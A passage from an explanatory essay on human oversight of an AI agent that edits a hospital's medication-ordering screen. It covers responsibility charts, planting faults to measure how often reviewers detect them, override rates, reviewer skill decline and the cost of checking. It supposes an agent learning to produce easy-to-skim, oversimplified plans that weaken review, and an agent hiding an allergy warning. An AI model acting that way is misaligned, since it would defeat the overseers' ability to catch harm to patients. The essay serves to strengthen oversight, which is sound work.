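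| Power to refuse | Can keep the agent switched off until software enforces the limits | Can stop the screen at any time | Can reject a model or restrict its use | Can reject a plan or send it back | Can refuse, delay or limit the release |
| Record kept | Signed limits | Harms, thresholds, complaints and every stop | Approval for one version and one use | The engineer's own findings and reasons | Signed decision, with an answer to each objection |
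| Accountable | Chief pharmacist | Director of nursing | Chief information officer | Chief information officer | Medical director |

The five tasks don't cover the running system, so the hospital adds a rule that the engineer on call may switch any ward back to the old screen at any time, without asking anyone.

Someone investigating a wrong dose could now get answers to several questions:

| Question | "A human reviews all AI changes" | The hospital's new document |
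|---|---|---|
| Who checked the change? | A human | The engineer on duty that day |
| What did the engineer see? | No answer | The plan, the code, the test results and the affected medicines |
| How long did the engineer have? | No answer | At least 30 minutes |
| Could the engineer refuse? | No answer | Yes |
| Who set the maximum dose? | No answer | The chief pharmacist |
| Who could have stopped the screen? | No answer | The patient safety lead or the engineer on call |
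| Which changes does a person check? | All of them | Those that affect doses, allergies or warnings |

The last row is a weaker promise than the old sentence. If the agent makes 60 changes a day, an engineer could keep the old promise by glancing at each one for two minutes. Under the new document, she spends up to three hours on the six plans most likely to hurt someone, and automated tests check the rest. This is probably safer, but only if the plans are sorted correctly, so the chief pharmacist should approve the rule for choosing which ones go to the engineer.

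### One accountable person for each task

Many organisations already divide work with a responsibility-assignment chart, usually called a RACI chart. *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)*, from a UCSF project office, describes a chart with tasks down the side, jobs along the top and a letter in each cell. NMSU's *RACI Matrix Quick Guide* defines the letters. The responsible person (R) completes the work, and the accountable person (A) ultimately answers for the result. People who are consulted (C) give their views beforehand, and people who are informed (I) receive updates but don't approve anything.

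According to PMI (2026), a professional body for project managers, the chart prevents two common failures: work that nobody owns, and work that everyone thinks somebody else owns. To prevent the second, each task must have exactly one accountable person, though several people can share the work.

Teams often break this rule because making several senior people accountable looks safer. Suppose the hospital makes both the chief pharmacist and the chief information officer accountable for allergy warnings. The agent then moves a warning so that it appears only after the doctor has signed the order. The pharmacist assumes the software staff checked the change, and the information officer assumes the pharmacy did. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, found a similar risk when they wrote down the roles for an AI hiring system, where each of the two official overseers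 might have left a problem to the other.

The University of Essex's *Responsibility matrix* tells teams to resolve any case where a task has more than one accountable role. It also mentions a version of the matrix with two extra roles, verifier and signatory. That version suits AI work well because the engineer who checks a plan and the director who signs the release have different jobs.

But a RACI chart does not record evidence, time or the power to refuse. A manager could mark the night engineer as accountable (A) in every row, which would follow the rule but set the engineer up as a scapegoat. The hospital can use the chart as a one-page index, but it still needs the longer table.

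Mao and colleagues suggest checking such documents for responsibilities that are incomplete, ambiguous, conflicting or impossible to trace. They also developed a table for deriving oversight requirements from gaps in responsibility. In a user study, experts rated the resulting requirements higher on average than those from an existing method on six of seven quality measures. Most participants were students, and nobody has tried the method on a real industrial project. It may help people write better requirements, but there is no evidence yet that it prevents accidents.

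### Handovers, absences and conflicting tasks

The hospital's agent may be halfway through a plan when the engineer goes home. Before leaving, she should write down which plans she has approved, what the agent hasn't finished and anything that worries her. The agent then pauses until the next engineer accepts the handover by name. Otherwise each engineer could spend half an hour thinking the other is in charge.

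Each role-holder also needs a deputy with the same training and access. The document should specify what happens if neither is available, and an absence should never lead to automatic approval. A plan to add a new drug can wait until Monday, but stopping a dangerous screen can't, so the engineer on call has that power too.

Some people can safely take on two tasks. The chief pharmacist could set the limits for the screen and also choose a model, if another team runs the tests. Other combinations create a conflict. If the clinical software manager chose the model and then fills in for the engineer who checks its plans, every plan she rejects suggests that she chose badly. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody oversee an AI system if they benefit when its output is approved. By that standard, the medical director shouldn't decide on the release after promising the board a launch date.

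A small hospital may not have enough people to separate every task. It could exchange reviewers with a neighbouring hospital for its most dangerous plans. If that isn't possible, it should record the conflict and have an outsider recheck some of the decisions.

### Conditions for effective oversight

Even a complete table shows only what the hospital intends to happen. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Gaube and colleagues, came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from computing, psychology, law and other fields. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity and judges its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. The paper sets out three conditions for monitoring a system and two for intervening.

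Suppose one of the agent's plans would hide the allergy warning on small screens. For the engineer to prevent this:

- The information must be available. The plan has to mention small screens.
- She must detect it, even if it is one line in 40 pages.
- She must interpret it correctly, which requires knowing that doctors on night rounds order medicines from tablets.
- She must be capable of acting. This includes having the authority and skill, but also being willing to act.
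- The intervention must be feasible. If the same plan also corrects a wrong dose, rejecting all of it could leave patients in danger.

The hospital's table covers information and authority fairly well, but not willingness. An engineer may have the authority to refuse a plan and still give in because 40 doctors are waiting for it. The table also doesn't show whether she would notice the line about small screens.

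Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, someone corrects individual outputs, as the engineer does. In the systemic layer, someone looks for patterns over time. A slow rise in wrong doses on the children's ward might not be visible in any single plan, so the patient safety lead should look for it every month. In the compliance layer, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. Checking the hospital's table against these layers shows that no one has been assigned the compliance job.

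The framework also distinguishes three abilities, each harder than the last: taking over when an AI system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the two together do better than either alone. The hospital needs at least the first two, and it has to test them separately. A drill in which a ward switches back to the old screen tests whether staff can take over, but not whether the engineer can spot a bad plan.

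Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and report that it clarified who was responsible for what. They didn't test whether organisations that use it have fewer accidents, so the hospital still has to find out whether its own arrangement works.

### Planting errors

The most direct test is to plant known errors and measure the detection rate. The hospital writes 30 faulty plans and mixes them with the real ones over six months. It counts a fault as caught only if the engineer rejects the plan for the right reason. Software prevents the planted plans from running, whatever the engineer decides.

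Other industries already test their workers on cases with known answers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) notes that American airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray pictures. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the testers know. The report, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes similar tests for AI companies. Outside researchers have tested the automated monitors at some of these companies, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no comparable public test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

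Suppose the hospital's engineers catch 24 of the 30 planted faults, a detection rate of 80%. With so few faults, luck could have affected the result a good deal. A standard formula for the 95% interval, called the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the measured rate (0.8), n is the number of planted faults (30) and z is 1.96. This gives 0.766 ± 0.139, or roughly 63% to 90%. By the missed-error formula, if the agent produced ten harmful plans, the engineers might miss anywhere from about one to about four of them.

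The hospital therefore hasn't shown that its engineers catch at least 80% of faults. They would have to catch 29 of the 30 for the lower end of the interval to exceed 80%. The hospital would need about 250 planted faults to measure a rate of about 80% to within five points either way. Thirty is still enough to reveal a serious problem, such as the engineers catching only four, which would clearly show that the arrangement had failed.

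The choice of planted faults can matter as much as their number. *EduPanel (2026)* tests whether human experts notice errors planted in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 55% of those that were four points off, and 44% overall. A hospital could get a high detection rate by planting obvious faults, so it should base the faults on its own past incidents where it can.

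The test should also include some planted omissions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and all the reviewers together caught 93. The seven that they all missed were pieces of information that Litvak had deleted. It is plausible, though not certain, that people have the same weakness. One of the hospital's planted plans could leave out the step that retests the allergy warning.

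The hospital must also count false alarms, because an engineer who rejects every plan will catch all 30 faults. The experts in the *EduPanel* study disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings.

Even a careful test may overestimate how often engineers catch faults. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test, and frequent planted faults could also keep engineers unusually alert. At six plans a day, planting 30 faults over six months would put one in about every 25 plans, and real faults may be much rarer.

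The hospital should set its pass mark before the test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* notes that, in hindsight, an organisation could justify any approach to oversight as the best possible one. It is less clear how often to repeat the test, but a new model or engineer is a good reason to do so, since either could change the detection rate.

### Override rates and logged approvals

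Planting errors takes effort, so managers may prefer to use the numbers they already have. But a logged approval shows only that somebody used the engineer's account to approve a plan at 14:10, not that she read the plan.

An override rate, the share of plans that the engineer rejects or changes, depends on the agent as well as the engineer. If the rate falls from 6% to 2%, the agent may be making fewer mistakes, or the engineer may have stopped looking for them. Planted faults help distinguish between these explanations because the hospital knows how many there were.

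Mitchell and colleagues suggest other warning signs, such as reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or a reviewer ceasing to ask for more information when the stakes rise. The hospital could use these signs to decide when to investigate. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that collecting this data is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use it to judge employees' performance. Measures also tend to become less useful once people have a reason to manipulate them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, an engineer with a target of rejecting 5% of plans can meet it by rejecting harmless ones.

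A better use of ordinary records is to note when each real fault was found. *Measuring AI R&D Automation (2026)* recommends recording whether people found a defect during review, between review and use, or after the work went into use. If the hospital's engineers found 12 faults during review and other people found three later, review caught 80% of the known faults. The true figure would be lower if other faults got past review and have not been found. This measure uses real faults, which planted ones may not resemble, so it complements the test with planted faults.

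### Whether overseeing AI makes people worse at it

A detection rate measured in January may not hold in December. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Like the control-room operators Bainbridge described, people who mostly approve an agent's work lose the skills they need to judge it. If the developer then trains the agent on their approvals, it may learn to produce confident, oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which would weaken the review further.

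The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies at several medical centres, which found a risk of losing skill after working with AI. The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have changed at the same time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* relies on the same study, so it does not independently confirm the finding. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a working paper that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but writing an essay is quite different from reviewing a plan. Other evidence comes from developers and a doctor describing their own experience.

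Dhanorkar and colleagues found that research on AI oversight is limited mostly to conceptual work and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Mitchell and colleagues describe no study that followed the same people overseeing agents for months and counted the errors they caught. Their argument is plausible, but nobody knows how large or how fast the decline would be.

One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan. They add that agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects. They seem right that the job is difficult, but their reply doesn't show that people can't get better at it. The hospital's engineers might well learn which mistakes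 the agent tends to make, though they might have to start again when the hospital changes the model.

The remedy depends on what has gone wrong. If the engineer is tired, she needs a break or a shorter shift. If she has forgotten how the ordering system works, she needs to practise without the AI. If she has got into the habit of agreeing with it, the hospital can add a step that makes her think before she approves.

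Mitchell and colleagues recommend all of these. The hospital might adopt them as follows:

- Friction: before she sees the agent's summary, the engineer writes down which medicines the plan could affect and what could go wrong.
- Rotation: after two hours of reviewing plans, she changes to other work.
- Practice: for one day a month, she makes changes to the ordering system herself, with the agent switched off.

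Each remedy has drawbacks. Friction takes time, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. Rotation adds handovers. The hospital should therefore add friction only to plans that could hurt someone, and plant errors to test whether the friction helps.

The tests can't reliably detect a gradual decline, however. Suppose the engineers catch 24 of 30 planted faults in the first half of the year and 18 of 30 in the second. Their detection rate has fallen from 80% to 60%, but the margin of error on the difference is about 23 points, so even this drop could be due to chance. The hospital shouldn't wait for proof before giving its engineers more practice, because a day a month is a small burden compared with a missed overdose.

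### Cost, outdated roles and paperwork

The obvious objection to all this is its cost. At six plans a day, the hospital pays for three hours of an engineer's time, as well as the trials, the tests and the deputies. *Counting the Bandages (2026)* gives a way to decide when checking is worthwhile. In its example, checking every line of a draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, or 600 minutes. If a full check catches every error, it saves time on average when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error.

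The hospital's engineers don't catch everything, so the calculation has to include their detection rate. Checking pays when the share of faulty plans is greater than

time per check / (detection rate × time lost to a missed fault).

Suppose a wrong maximum dose would take 500 hours of staff time to investigate and put right, and a 30-minute check catches 80% of such errors. Checking then saves time overall if more than 0.5 / (0.8 × 500), or one in 800, of such plans are faulty. The case for checking is much stronger once harm to the patient is included. If a plan only changes the colour of a button, and a mistake takes an hour to fix, the same check would waste the hospital engineer's time unless more than 62.5% of such plans were faulty.

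A partial check can also catch many errors for the time it takes. *Counting the Bandages* tested an AI reviewer on drafts that each contained one wrong figure. When the reviewer could look up only one figure per draft, it caught 32% of the errors. With nine lookups it caught all of them, but the work took nine times as long.

A shorter version of the document is enough when mistakes are easy to see and undo, and unlikely to hurt anyone. If the agent also updates the staff news page, the hospital needs only one sentence for that work: "The communications officer reads each change before it appears and can restore the previous page." This is still much better than "a human reviews all AI changes", because it specifies who checks, what they check, when they check it and what they can do about a mistake. The patient safety lead should decide which work qualifies for the shorter version, because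 the team doing the work has a reason to choose it.

Precise roles also go out of date as people leave and vendors replace models. The hospital can reduce this problem by connecting the responsibilities document to the agent's permissions. If the named engineer's account closes and nobody has taken over the role, the agent can't get a plan approved and stops. This is inconvenient, but it forces someone to update the document. Changes that don't affect an account are harder to notice, such as a new duty that cuts the engineer's time per plan from 30 minutes to 10. The accountable person should therefore check each row every six months, and whenever the model changes or someone stops the screen.

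The third objection is that staff will fill in the table, file it and carry on as before. This is a real risk, and adding columns would increase it. The hospital can check by making unannounced visits to people named in the table. It might ask the engineer which plan she last rejected and why, or ask the patient safety lead to stop the screen on a test ward. If the lead has to phone three people for permission, the hospital should fix that before editing the table.
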